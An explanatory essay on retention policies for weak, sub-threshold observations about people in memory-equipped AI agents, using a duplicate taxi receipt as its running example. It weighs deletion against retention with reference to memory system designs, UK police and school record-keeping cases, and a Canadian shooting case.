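# Retention policies for sub-threshold observations in memory-equipped AI agents

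## What a sub-threshold observation is and where an agent stores it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person or an organisation. It reads files and mail, operates other software, and works through a job in many steps. Many agents now have persistent memory, so they can store information in one session and use it in later ones. In ordinary work, such an agent comes across things about people that look odd but give it no good reason to report anyone, refuse a request or take any other step. These are sub-threshold observations, and a retention policy governs what happens to them.

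Suppose a company runs an office agent that can read staff mail and expense files. In May, while drawing up a travel budget for the sales department, the agent finds the same €38 taxi receipt, with the same number, in one employee's March and April claims. The employee may have tried to collect the fare twice, but may also have scanned the receipt twice by mistake, or the taxi firm may have sent it twice. The sum is small, nobody has asked for an audit, and the company has told the agent to contact finance only about large or repeated irregularities. The agent judges the duplicate too weak to report and finishes the budget. Once the session closes, the observation will be available in later sessions only if it was saved to memory.

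### Concern without action

An observation is something an agent perceives about a person while doing a task, such as a line in an email or an entry in a file. The observed person is whoever the observation is about. That person need not use the agent, and the employee with the taxi receipt may never have done so. The action threshold is the level of evidence and severity at which the agent or its operator (the organisation that runs it) reports, refuses, warns or otherwise acts. OpenAI, for instance, applies one when it decides whether to refer a ChatGPT user to the police. A sub-threshold observation is one that raised some concern but fell short of that level.

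The threshold combines evidence with severity, so an observation can fall short on either. Proof that someone took a box of pens home is strong evidence of something too small to act on. An ambiguous remark about hurting a colleague is weak evidence of something serious, and many operators would act on it despite far more doubt than they would accept about taxi fares. The receipt is weak evidence of something minor. Later observations may settle the doubt when evidence is weak, but waiting does not help with a matter that is already proven and trivial. However, the company's instruction covers repeated irregularities, and an agent with no record of the first duplicate cannot recognise a second one as a repeat.

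Agents also store other things about people that resemble sub-threshold observations but need different handling. One is an irrelevant detail that never raised a concern, such as the taxi's route from the station to a trade fair. Another is a cleared suspicion, where the agent had a concern and then found the explanation, such as an email in which the taxi firm apologises for sending the receipt twice. If the agent stores the duplicate receipt without the apology, it reopens the suspicion.

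A user preference, such as a request to list expenses by date, usually comes from the person it concerns, who wants the agent to remember it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that carry information from session to session, distinguishes preferences, which are standing instructions the agent applies, from plain facts, which are evidence it reasons over. The receipt is weak evidence, and the employee submitted it to get a fare back, not to inform the agent's view of the employee's honesty.

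### From the context window to expiry

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three places where a deployed agent can hold information: the model's weights, the context window, and stores outside the model such as logs, profiles, documents and search indices. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the receipt is not stored there. It enters the context window, which is the text the model has available at a given moment. In May that text includes the two claims, the agent's instructions and perhaps a working note such as "possible duplicate, below reporting level".

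*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, distinguishes an agent's context window from its memory store. The context disappears when the process ends, while the memory store persists and grows, either automatically or through the user's edits. Anthropic's hosted agents use the same division. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context, and the agent carries information forward by writing text documents to a memory store, which it opens and edits with ordinary file tools.

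The system must then decide whether to write the receipt to memory. Designers have little agreed guidance on this decision. Ding and colleagues found no widely used criterion for what to store or discard that considers whether the record can carry an authority, a scope and a trace of its source. Systems choose by salience or by how well the material compresses. A duplicate receipt stands out from forty ordinary ones for the same reason that it caused concern, so a filter based on salience would tend to select the observations whose retention is in dispute. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, recommends an explicit capture policy and counts speculative conclusions among the weaker candidates for storage.

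In many products the next step is extraction. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes this process for its AgentCore Memory service in *Memory types*. An application first saves its exchanges with the agent as raw events. A background process then extracts facts, summaries and preferences and merges them with what the long-term store already holds. The raw event for the receipt might run to several hundred words and include the agent's doubts. The extracted fact might read "Employee submitted one taxi receipt twice," which is accurate but leaves out the doubts. AAIF asks memory systems to keep enough information to tell explicit statements from inference, and to record the source and time of observation, partly because an extracted fact can be wrong before it reaches storage.

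Merging goes further by replacing several observations with one general claim. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives a harmless example in which a user corrects the date format on three separate days, and the agent replaces the three episodes with the fact that this user prefers the day before the month. If the agent also comes across a missing hotel invoice in June and a late claim in August, the same operation could turn three small oddities into "unreliable with expenses". This entry is a derived memory, meaning any summary, profile entry, index entry or inference that a system makes from a stored observation. Ding and colleagues point out that summaries tend to lose their sources. When that happens, a reader of the profile can't tell that the judgement rests on a receipt, an invoice and a missed deadline.

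Some evidence suggests that agents work better without this step. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, agents that could retain, delete or consolidate their past episodes retained them by default and outperformed agents that had to consolidate. Unlike puzzles, observations about people raise privacy concerns. A raw episode preserves the date and the doubt, but also the employee's name and whatever else was in the file.

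The system indexes each record so that it can find the record later. One method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together; another lists the words each record contains. If a manager asks in October whether the employee should have a company credit card, an embedding search may return the taxi receipt, even though the question doesn't mention taxis, because both texts concern an employee and company money. Other systems store people and events as points in a graph and link them. A dossier is a set of observations about one person, linked so that someone can read them together. Ordinary indexing can produce one even if nobody set out to investigate the employee.

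Retrieval puts the selected records back into the context window, where they influence the next answer. Researchers study this stage the most. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 269 of the 435 works touch on it, compared with 68 that deal with what an agent observes and 66 that deal with forgetting. The usual benchmarks test whether the right content comes back, but not whether it was appropriate to use for the request. An agent that used the receipt from a travel budget in a credit-card decision would pass them.

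Expiry comes last and is often partial. The most common approach to forgetting lowers a record's rank over time, but the record stays in the store and the right query can still retrieve it. Deletion can also be incomplete. According to AWS's *Create an AgentCore Memory*, a customer can keep raw events for up to 365 days, but that setting doesn't cover the extracted sentence about the taxi receipt, which is a separate record. In Anthropic's own stores, deleting a memory leaves its earlier versions in place for a retention period, according to *Delete a Memory*. Information that someone can still recover after a deletion is deletion residue, and it complicates any later audit.

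### Types of memory, and the log

Designers take their names for types of memory from psychology. Episodic memory holds particular events, semantic memory holds general facts, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. *Learning to Remember* (2026) treats these terms as a design vocabulary and cautions against reading them as evidence that language models remember as people do. Many agents keep all three as text entries in a single store, distinguished only by a tag. The distinction still matters because the same observation has different effects depending on which type of memory it is stored as.

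| Where the observation goes | What that store holds | How the receipt might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | Particular events, with time and task | "In May, while preparing the travel budget, found one taxi receipt in both the March and April claims. Cause unknown." |
| Semantic memory | General facts without their occasion | "This employee has filed duplicate claims." |
| Procedural memory | Rules and methods for later tasks | "Check this employee's claims for duplicates before totalling." |
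| Log | The record of the agent's operation | The full text of both claims, the model's working notes and the time of each file access |

The procedural entry may do the employee the most harm because it directs extra scrutiny at one person without giving the reason, and it stays in effect after someone deletes the episode behind it. More generally, according to AAIF, an observation can gain more authority than it should when a store mixes approved instructions with notes the agent inferred.

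The log is separate from working memory, and operators keep it for security, debugging and accountability. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), calls such records a "shadow memory" and treats them as both a safeguard and a danger. They let an operator reconstruct what an agent did, but they also capture prompts and inferences, including data about third parties unrelated to the task. If one language model serves payroll, travel and recruitment, its log collects personal information from all three. A rule that forbids the agent to write the receipt into memory doesn't affect the copy in the log unless it also covers logs. Regulators' advice on agent memory covers both memory and logs.

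### Storage that nobody chose

An observation can pass through most of these stages without anyone deciding that it is worth keeping. The AWS service runs extraction automatically after an application saves a raw event. Many agents also compact long sessions, replacing older text with a shorter summary when the session outgrows the context window. AAIF notes that a mistaken conclusion can remain in the summary after its supporting material is gone. The duplicate receipt might end up as half a line in a summary written so that the agent could finish the budget. Users may not be able to see any of this. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found a gap between what the agents store and what their users can see.

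An agent can also store an observation long after the event. In May 2026 Anthropic launched dreaming, which *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and extracts patterns. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 session transcripts, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. It leaves the old store unchanged. Even if the office agent wrote nothing about the receipt in May, the transcript of that session persists until someone deletes it. A dream in September can read it alongside the sessions with the missing invoice and the late claim, and may record a pattern that no single session contained.

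Developers can give a dream instructions about what to focus on or ignore, and they can inspect the output and discard it. But the agent's choice to leave the receipt out of memory lasts only until the next dream, unless the developer deletes the transcript or steers the dream away from it.

### A worked system: MEMOIR

Early designs fixed the value of a memory when they stored it. In Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of characters in a small town, a language model rated each new memory's importance once. MemGPT, from the same year, mainly managed space, moving text between a small context and a large archive much as an operating system moves data between working memory and disk.

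Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, describe a research system that revises importance after use. It appends every new interaction to the store without asking a language model whether the interaction is worth keeping, which takes about 7 milliseconds. The office agent's session about the travel budget would go in whole. Everything that matters for the receipt then happens at retrieval. For each query the system scores the candidate memories roughly as follows:

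score = similarity × (1 + 0.1 × relevance + importance) + 0.3 × word match − redundancy penalty + exploration bonus

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures closeness in meaning to the query. Importance also runs from 0 to 1, and at its maximum it nearly doubles the weight of similarity. The exploration bonus favours memories that the system has seldom retrieved:

bonus = 0.05 × √( log(1 + t) / (1 + n) )

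Here t is the number of queries so far and n is the number of times the system has retrieved this memory. After 1,000 queries, a memory that has never been retrieved gets a bonus of about 0.13, while one with twenty retrievals gets about 0.03. The bonus of an unretrieved memory also grows slowly as queries accumulate, from 0.11 after 100 queries to 0.15 after 10,000. These bonuses are modest, and the receipt can benefit only if the similarity or word search first returns it as a candidate. Between two candidates of otherwise similar merit, the bonus favors the one retrieved less often.

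After each answer the system assigns credit. It computes τ, the share of a memory's distinct words that occur in the answer, and updates the memory's importance:

importance = min(1, importance + 0.3 × τ × d)

The factor d is smaller for memories ranked lower. If half the words of the receipt note appear in an answer, the note's importance rises by at most 0.15. The system applies this update only when the model's average confidence in its wording reaches 0.80, but it always increases the retrieval count. Word overlap measures whether the note was used, not whether the suspicion was correct. If the October answer about the credit card mentions that the employee submitted one taxi receipt twice in spring, the note gains importance. The next question about the employee is then more likely to retrieve it, even though there is no new evidence.

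In the system Anand and colleagues tested, a memory's importance never falls. They tried three mechanisms that let credit fade or held it back, and each lowered the system's success in finding evidence for questions that draw on several memories, by between 4.60 and 5.92 percentage points. They also tried deleting memories that seemed to have little use, but between 64% and 84% of those deletions were judged harmful in an independent check. These results give engineers good reason to keep material that looks worthless today. However, they come from LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long dialogues with questions about what the speakers said, which doesn't penalize remembering too much about someone.

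The system cleans up its memory store every eight queries. It may merge overlapping memories into a shorter text if at least two of three differently worded checks find no loss and the text passes tests of length and vocabulary. The researchers audited 100 such merges and found no lost facts, compared with 18 losses in 100 merges without the checks. The merged memory inherits the highest importance of any of its parts, so a forgotten receipt can end up with the same importance as a note the agent consults every week. The system archives the originals, and the operator can restore them.

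An optional operation makes a memory inactive when a newer one contradicts it, though the older memory again remains on file. Its checks treat two memories as independent if both can be true at once. Suppose the taxi firm's apology arrives in June. Both memories are true, because the receipt did appear in two claims and the firm did send it twice. The suspicion would therefore probably stay active alongside its explanation, and a later search could return one without the other.

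Anand and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their ethics statement. If sensitive or biased memories keep appearing in successful answers, the feedback makes them more likely to return. They recommend retention limits, data minimisation, audits of high-importance memories, and user-controlled deletion. User-controlled deletion would do little for the employee, who is not the user.

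### What a retention rule has to settle

A retention rule sets what an agent stores, in what form, for how long, and who may read it. The company with the office agent must first decide whether the receipt goes into memory at all, and that decision has to cover automatic extraction, logs and dreams as well as the notes the agent writes for itself. If the receipt does go in, the company must choose whether to store it as a full episode with its doubts attached, a bare fact, or perhaps an anonymous mark in a tally. Any time limit must also cover derived memories, or the profile entry will remain after the episode is deleted.

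Access depends partly on architecture. AEPD describes a range from one common repository to separate compartments for each purpose, case and user. Anthropic lets developers create separate stores by user, team or project and make them read-only. Where several agents share a memory, a note from travel-budget work can reach the agent that prepares promotion files. The rule must also specify which records the system may link. The receipt, the hotel invoice and the late claim mean little separately, but read together they may reveal something about the employee or wrongly suggest it.

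On the deletion view, the agent should erase the receipt once it decides not to act, because a record of unproven suspicion exposes the employee to harm without adequate grounds. On the retention view, it should keep the receipt, because a real pattern of fraud or danger may consist entirely of observations too weak to report individually. On the restricted-retention view, it may keep the receipt only under seal, as part of a count, or until a fixed date, so that a pattern can still emerge without anyone browsing the employee's record in the meantime.

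## The case for deleting observations that led to no action

The case for deletion rests on four claims, which the duplicate taxi receipt illustrates. First, the agent considered the duplicate and decided not to report it, so the observation has served its purpose. Second, the employee doesn't know that the agent noticed the duplicate, and so can't explain it. Third, a note about an unexplained oddity will influence how people, or the agent itself, judge the employee later. Fourth, staff who expect the agent to keep such notes will censor themselves, even if they have nothing to hide. Deletion also leaves less for a leak or a court order to expose, and data protection law sometimes requires it, but the four claims would matter even if the store were secure and lawful.

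British police have long kept records about people they had no grounds to charge. Two court cases about those records tested most of these claims.

### When an observation has served its purpose

The European Court of Human Rights, in *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), ruled on police records about John Catt, a peace activist born in 1925. From 2005 he joined protests by Smash EDO, a group that wanted to close an arms manufacturer's operations in Brighton. The group's protests often involved serious disorder. Police arrested Catt twice for obstructing the highway, but he was never convicted of anything. In March 2010 he asked the police for their records on him and received 66 entries from a database on "domestic extremism". Thirteen concerned events other than Smash EDO protests, including a trade union conference. Most entries gave little more than his name, address, date of birth and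 presence. The police refused to delete them and gave no reasons.

Catt lost in the High Court in 2012, won in the Court of Appeal in 2014, and lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2015 by four votes to one. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading opinion in the Supreme Court, argued that police gather most intelligence indiscriminately and can judge its value only in hindsight, when later analysis reveals a pattern. If he is right, a weak observation still has a purpose after the police decide not to act on it, because they can compare it with later ones. The Court of Appeal had wanted evidence that the information was useful, and found it striking that the official in charge of the database never said that years of information about Catt had helped the police at all.

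The European court ruled unanimously that keeping Catt's data violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. It accepted that police must collect information before they can evaluate it, and that they had good reason to collect Catt's details, since he had repeatedly and publicly aligned himself with a violent protest group. But it found no pressing need to keep them. The rules required police to hold the data for at least six years before a review and set no maximum, and the judges saw no clear sign that anyone had reviewed it meaningfully. The entries also revealed political opinions, which European law protects more strongly than most personal data.

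The government had also argued that finding and deleting every entry would be too much work. The judges answered that a state can't build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty as a reason to keep its contents. A company whose agent has spread the receipt across summaries, indexes and logs might make the same excuse.

Even so, the judgment supports deletion less than Catt's victory suggests. The court accepted that police may have needed his data for some time after collecting it, but objected to the lack of any definite end, which supports a time limit more than immediate deletion. Catt's conduct was also lawful and political, whereas deliberately claiming a taxi fare twice is misconduct. Article 8 is also addressed to public authorities rather than employers.

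How long the receipt stays useful depends on what the company asked the agent to do. If the job was only to draw up a budget, the observation had no further use after May. But the company also wants to hear about repeated irregularities, so the first duplicate stays useful for as long as a second would count as a repeat. An operator that can't name any later finding that would make a note useful has no good argument against deleting it.

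### Suspicions nobody can answer

Catt at least knew enough to ask for his file, but the answers were incomplete. After a clear-out of the database, the police appeared to hold two reports that mentioned him. The government found four more after the Supreme Court ruled. The police replied to another request from him in 2015 by saying that an intelligence database "loses all efficacy if it is not kept confidential".

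The case of Harry Miller, a former police officer, shows how little it can take to create such a record. Miller wrote comments on Twitter that a transgender woman considered transphobic, and she complained, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Police retention of non-crime hate incident data* (2022). An officer from Humberside Police visited him at work in January 2019, as Police Professional's *Former police officer wins appeal over 'hate incident' guidance* (2021) reports, and the force recorded a "non-crime hate incident". National guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, required officers to record an incident whenever the victim or anyone else perceived hostility or prejudice, according to the Court of Appeal's *Miller v College of Policing summary* (2021).

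In December 2021 the Court of Appeal held that parts of this guidance breached Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression (Proud, 2021, *The Miller's Tale continues*). The ruling overturned a 2020 High Court decision. The case note *Hate-Incident Guidance Inflexible and Unlawful* reports that the guidance contained no test of whether recording was proportionate and no instructions on wording a record or telling its subject. The court did not forbid such records. In a parliamentary answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government read the judgment as allowing them if robust safeguards keep the interference with free expression proportionate.

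Policy has since moved towards recording less. Under a 2023 code of practice, police may record the subject's personal data only where there is a real risk of significant harm or of a future crime. Below that level, forces should record the circumstances without that data, according to the College of Policing's *Responding to non-crime hate incidents* (2020, updated 2023). In March 2026 the government announced that it would scrap non-crime hate incidents. Under the college's *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* (2026), trained staff will first decide whether a report has a genuine policing purpose, and police will record personal data only if it does. Police will record reports that pass a higher threshold as antisocial behaviour with a "prejudice qualifier".

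In August 2026, Full Fact's *Has the government reversed changes to the monitoring of antisemitic and Islamophobic hate?* (2026) found that the repeal of the 2023 code had become law but was not yet in force. The Home Office had not published the new recording standard and was aiming for early 2027. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) welcomed the decision but warned against a mere rebrand, because its research had found that earlier "reform" led police to record more lawful speech.

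Deciding what to do with old records has proved harder than deciding what to do with new ones. Herbert, chair of the College of Policing, told the House of Lords that police bodies thought it disproportionately burdensome to go back and delete everything (*There is broad agreement that Non-Crime Hate Incidents must go*). Lord Young of Acton then proposed that police delete records below the new threshold "upon discovery", for instance when someone asks to see their own file (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). This would save work, but it would help people only if they suspect that a record exists or an officer happens to come across it.

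An agent's notes are even harder to discover. Frazier and Joseph (2025) point out in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* that an agent may draw inaccurate inferences about someone from conversations with other people, and ask how that person would find or correct what the agent had stored.

Instead of deleting a suspicion that the employee has had no chance to answer, the agent could ask whether the second claim was a mistake, which might settle the matter in a minute. Asking is riskier when the suspicion is more serious. It may warn someone who really is doing wrong, and the College of Policing cautions that careless contact can alert a person's family or employer to a complaint. An agent that asked about every oddity would also make employees feel watched. The fairness argument for deletion is strongest when the operator wants to keep a suspicion but is not prepared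 to raise it with the person.

### How a stored suspicion colours later judgement

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords complained that people may never learn of a hate incident logged against them, yet may fail to get sensitive jobs or visas because of it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Non-crime Hate Incidents Debate* (2025). Such a record can reach an employer through an enhanced criminal record check, which employers can request for work with children, for example. A chief officer may add non-conviction information to the check if it seems relevant. In 2021 checks in England, Wales and Northern Ireland carried 4,317 such additions, covering all kinds of non-conviction information, and people disputed 117 of them (2.7%).

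Yet Herbert told the Lords that the police review had found no case in which disclosing a non-crime hate incident in this way had stopped someone from getting a job. This is good evidence that the best-known harm is rare. But the finding covers only formal disclosure, not whether officers treat a person differently because they have seen the name before. Police leaders seem to think wording matters, since the new records will avoid the terms "suspect" and "victim".

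In Catt's case Lord Sumption thought the records carried no stigma, partly because they were for police use and no employer could see them. An office agent's records belong to the employer. If a note about the receipt comes up in the October search about a company credit card, it can count against the employee even if no one discloses it and the manager never sees it.

The note also lacks the evidence on the other side. An agent has no reason to record forty ordinary receipts, so the October search returns one oddity and nothing to compare it with. A careful reader would ask how many claims the employee had filed, but the memory store doesn't contain the answer. The police cases don't allow a comparison with and without such a note. An experiment could run the same credit-card request both ways and measure how far the note shifts the agent's advice.

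Lady Hale sided with the majority against Catt, but she would have been inclined to find it unjustified if the police had gathered everything about him into a single record under his name. The mosaic theory addresses the same concern about collections. On the deletion view, even one note is enough to raise concern if it is all the reader knows about the person.

### Self-censorship

In law, a chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or conduct because they fear the consequences. The European court held that keeping Catt's data "must have had" one. It inferred this from the political nature of the data, without measuring anyone's behaviour. Catt himself may not have been deterred, since police reports from April and July 2011, a year or more after he asked for his file, still mention him at protests and other events.

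*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports online interviews with 18 people in China, most of them students, about memory in chatbots, especially ChatGPT. The interviews covered how participants thought memory worked, what they were willing to share and what they feared. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes. They both coded a fifth of the data separately and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

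Several participants kept information out of their chats, including bank card numbers, home addresses, unpublished papers and political views. One filtered out significant personal data before typing, another erased identifying details, and some refused to use memory or started afresh to avoid it. Leaving out a bank card number is ordinary caution and does not harm public debate. The court's concern applies more closely to withheld political views, but the study reports only one participant who withheld them.

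Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sense of constant monitoring may lead to self-censorship, but their interviews were not designed to measure this. With only 18 volunteers, aged between 19 and 27, the study can't show how common any of this is. It also had no comparison group using a chatbot without memory, so it can't separate the effect of memory from a general distrust of technology companies. Some participants believed that their chats were used directly to train the model. Others thought that the chatbot forgot everything when they closed the window, so its memory can hardly have deterred them.

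The participants were also talking about what they had typed themselves, whereas the employee with the taxi receipt never typed anything to the agent and is in a position more like Catt's. To test the effect directly, researchers could give two comparable teams the same office agent, tell one team that the agent keeps weak observations and the other that it deletes them, and compare what people write and report over several months. If staff became reluctant to mention mistakes in email, the company would lose information it needs far more than the receipt.

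One interview answer raises a problem for the deletion view. A participant could delete a memory on screen but doubted that the company had removed it from its database. If staff share that doubt, erasing the receipt protects the employee from the October search, but it won't make anyone speak more freely unless the company announces its rule and gives people some reason to believe it.

### Short-lived memory for agents

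In *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail*, Navaie applies the case for deletion to the design of an imagined home assistant that controls heating, blinds and car charging. A typical setup would keep detailed logs, cached data and brief reflections on each week, which together can grow into a long-lived profile of the household. Navaie would limit the assistant's working memory to a single week's run, keep its reflections short and structured, and set an expiry date for any data that persists.

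Each plan, cache, embedding and log would also carry the number of the run that produced it, so that one command could delete the whole run, locally and in the cloud, and confirm the deletion. For the office agent, the command would delete the working note about the receipt, its index entry and its copy in the log. The scheme works best if the agent never merges memories across runs. Once a summary combines the May receipt with a hotel invoice from June, the agent can't delete one run completely without damaging the memory of the other.

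Navaie also wants agents to use the least intrusive means that works. An assistant should not use a camera to check whether a room is occupied if a motion sensor is enough. By the same reasoning, an agent drawing up a travel budget could work from monthly totals without opening individual receipts. It would then never see the duplicate, so nobody would have to decide what to do with it.

These are design proposals, and Navaie gives no measurements of what an agent loses by following them. In his example, the people observed are mostly the residents, who can inspect the agent's records and delete a run themselves. A visiting cleaner could not do this, and neither could the office employee, so the agent has to delete its observations of them automatically.

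Frazier and Joseph also worry about long memories, which they compare to "a permanent surveillance file", but they are less sure about the remedy. They imagine someone who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy, later asks it to order lunch, and is hospitalized after eating a spring roll with peanut sauce. An observed person may also be harmed by a deletion, without having had any say in it.

### Records that clear someone

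Suppose the taxi firm's apology arrives in June. The agent matches it to the duplicate receipt, concludes that the employee did nothing wrong, and deletes everything it has stored about the matter. The March and April claims are still in the expense files, so in November an auditor or another agent can find the same duplicate and begin again, with no sign that anyone has checked it. The apology may still be in somebody's mailbox, but the auditor has no reason to look there.

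Catt benefited from a record of this kind. In July 2010 the police noted that he was not known to have acted violently and did not appear to help coordinate the protests. Lord Toulson, the only Supreme Court judge to side with him, relied on that assessment, and the European court also counted it in his favour. Catt needed the 66 entries too. If the police had quietly erased them the week before his request, he could not have proved that the police had been keeping them.

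A defender of deletion can argue that if every trace of a suspicion were deleted at once, the employee would need no record clearing them. But the expense files must stay for accounting reasons, and the log may stay for security. However, anyone who reads a clearing note such as "checked for expense fraud, cleared" learns that someone once suspected the employee, and some readers will wonder why.

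The explanation would be better attached to the document that caused the concern. A line in the expense file could read "taxi firm issued this receipt twice, pay one fare". An auditor who finds the duplicate would then see the explanation too, and a search for the employee's name in the agent's memory would bring up nothing. The agent may need someone in finance to add the line, but it would be passing on a correction rather than an accusation.

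Navaie's design offers a further safeguard, a minimal audit trail that has its own expiry date and holds only the essential details of each event. These details alone could mislead, because a record that the agent opened one employee's claims twice in June looks like evidence of suspicion. Each entry should therefore include the outcome of the check, and that explanation should last at least as long as any copy of the record, so that no copy remains without it.

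In May, though, the agent had no explanation for the duplicate, and most weak observations are never explained. Deleting the receipt at that point destroys no evidence that would clear the employee.

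## The case for keeping weak signals

On the retention view, an observation too weak to act on is still worth keeping because it may become significant when combined with later ones. Deleting the taxi receipt in May may remove the first evidence of a pattern, though it removes nothing that would clear the employee. An agent that deletes each duplicate fare will treat the next one, in July or September, as a first mistake, and will never report the repeated irregularities the company wants reported.

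### Harms that only a pattern reveals

Some acts are wrong only when repeated. Walking past a colleague's house one evening is not odd, but doing it every evening for a month may be stalking. An agent that waits for one decisive observation will never act in such a case, because no single evening is enough evidence.

People handle such cases partly by remembering. A bookkeeper who dismissed the receipt in May would probably recall it in July, even without a policy requiring it. If the company gives the bookkeeper's work to an agent that forgets people between sessions, it loses that vigilance, and it may not notice because nobody ever wrote it into a job description.

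Wrongdoers can also exploit a threshold. If the company told the agent to report only irregularities above €100, an employee who overclaimed €90 every month could collect €1,080 a year without being reported. An agent that added up the amounts would report the employee in the second month. The company must announce a deletion rule if staff are to speak freely, but the announcement makes this exploitation easier because dishonest employees then also know that the agent won't add up small sums.

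The amounts in this example can simply be added because they are certain. Suspicions are harder to combine, since twelve duplicates may all come from one faulty scanner, and their weight as evidence depends on how much more likely a cheat is to produce them than an honest colleague is.

Deletion is easier to defend in the case of the receipt because the claims stay in the expense files. The company can check everyone's claims for duplicates once a year and find any pattern without keeping a note on anybody. This check also treats employees alike, while the agent notices only what is in the files it happens to open. But the check finds only what someone thought to look for, in records that still exist. The case for retention is stronger for observations that leave no other trace, such as a remark in an unrecorded call.

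### What the police knew about Ian Huntley

In August 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker, murdered two ten-year-old girls, Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman, in Soham, Cambridgeshire. Between 1995 and 1999 Humberside Police, in another part of England, had dealt with allegations of eight sexual offences by Huntley and investigated him over a ninth. Some concerned girls under sixteen, and others were allegations of rape. None led to a conviction, and none came up in the vetting check when he took the caretaker's job in late 2001.

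The government asked Sir Michael Bichard, a former senior civil servant, to find out why. His inquiry reported in 2004 that Humberside officers had largely treated the allegations one at a time and that many did not understand their own intelligence system. One officer drew several allegations together in a report that described Huntley as a serial sex attacker, but the force later deleted it. Cambridgeshire police, who ran the vetting check, searched the national police computer under Nixon, a surname Huntley also used, but not under Huntley.

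Humberside's chief constable at first blamed data protection law for the missing records. Bichard blamed the force's own failings, and recommended a national intelligence system and a code of practice on how police create, review, keep, delete and share information. The failure to keep a usable record of Huntley thus helped bring about the code, which followed in 2005. The code led to the rules that let police hold entries on John Catt, a peace activist, for at least six years before a review.

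The Huntley case supports linking records more than it supports storing minor observations. Rape allegations are serious, and some of those against Huntley might have justified firmer action when they arrived. A duplicate taxi receipt is a far weaker signal. A complete record might well have kept Huntley out of the job, but nobody can show that it would have saved the girls. They attended a different school from the one where he worked, and Bichard concluded that none of the institutional failures had led to their deaths.

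### Low-level concerns in English schools

English schools now record much weaker signals about the adults who work in them, known as low-level concerns. These were added in September 2021 to *Keeping children safe in education*, the statutory guidance for schools and colleges. Under the latest edition, in force since 1 September 2026, a school's policy on staff behaviour should still cover them, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

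Judicium Education's *Managing Low-Level Concerns Around Adults in your Setting* defines a low-level concern as any concern, however small, that an adult working for the school may have acted inconsistently with the staff code of conduct, in a way that falls short of the harm threshold. At that threshold, the school must treat the matter as an allegation that the adult may pose a risk to children. The definition covers conduct outside work and includes concerns that amount to no more than "a sense of unease or a 'nagging doubt'". A low-level concern is therefore very close to a sub-threshold observation.

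*Safeguarding in schools and low level concerns*, from the teachers' union NASUWT, explains that schools should record every low-level concern, with its details, its context and the action taken. They should then review the records for patterns, which is the official reason for keeping them. NSPCC Learning's *Responding low level concerns in education*, from a children's charity, calls it good practice to keep the record at least until the person leaves the job, which for a teacher may be thirty years.

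Some of the research behind the policy comes from Marcus Erooga, who looked for common factors in 20 serious case reviews of sexual abuse in UK organisations between 2010 and 2016. The law firm Farrer & Co draws on that work and its own surveys in its guidance, *Developing and implementing a low level concerns policy* (2023). Case reviews are a good way to learn which signs colleagues noticed and failed to pass on. But all 20 cases involved abuse, so researchers would also have to follow the files of ordinary staff to estimate how many harmless teachers would have built up a similar file.

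The school rule also comes with a procedure that an agent's private note lacks. Under NSPCC Learning's *Low level concerns*, a named senior person reviews each concern and speaks to all the adults involved, including witnesses, unless an outside agency advises against it. The reviewer considers any pattern, decides whether to act, and records the decision and the reasons for it. Safeguarding records in general should include a summary, actions, decisions, rationale and outcomes, according to a draft quick reference for staff in the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2026). A teacher who gave a pupil a lift home in a storm can therefore explain why and have the explanation recorded in the file.

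Under the same procedure, someone in finance would have to ask the office agent's employee about the receipt and file the answer with the concern. This would address the complaint that people can't answer a suspicion that is hidden from them, but it takes staff time. Schools can justify that time because the possible harm to a child is so serious, while the company would struggle to justify it for €38.

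### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police alleged that Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 before taking her own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They found that the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy, and the company closed the account. They also considered referring the same conversations to the police, but a referral had a higher threshold, and they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met it.

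OpenAI also had a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts. It missed Van Rootselaar's second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company then passed the account to the police.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*, Canadian politicians had already summoned OpenAI's leaders over the missing referral. The government considered this a failure and threatened to regulate chatbots if companies could not show they had proper safeguards.

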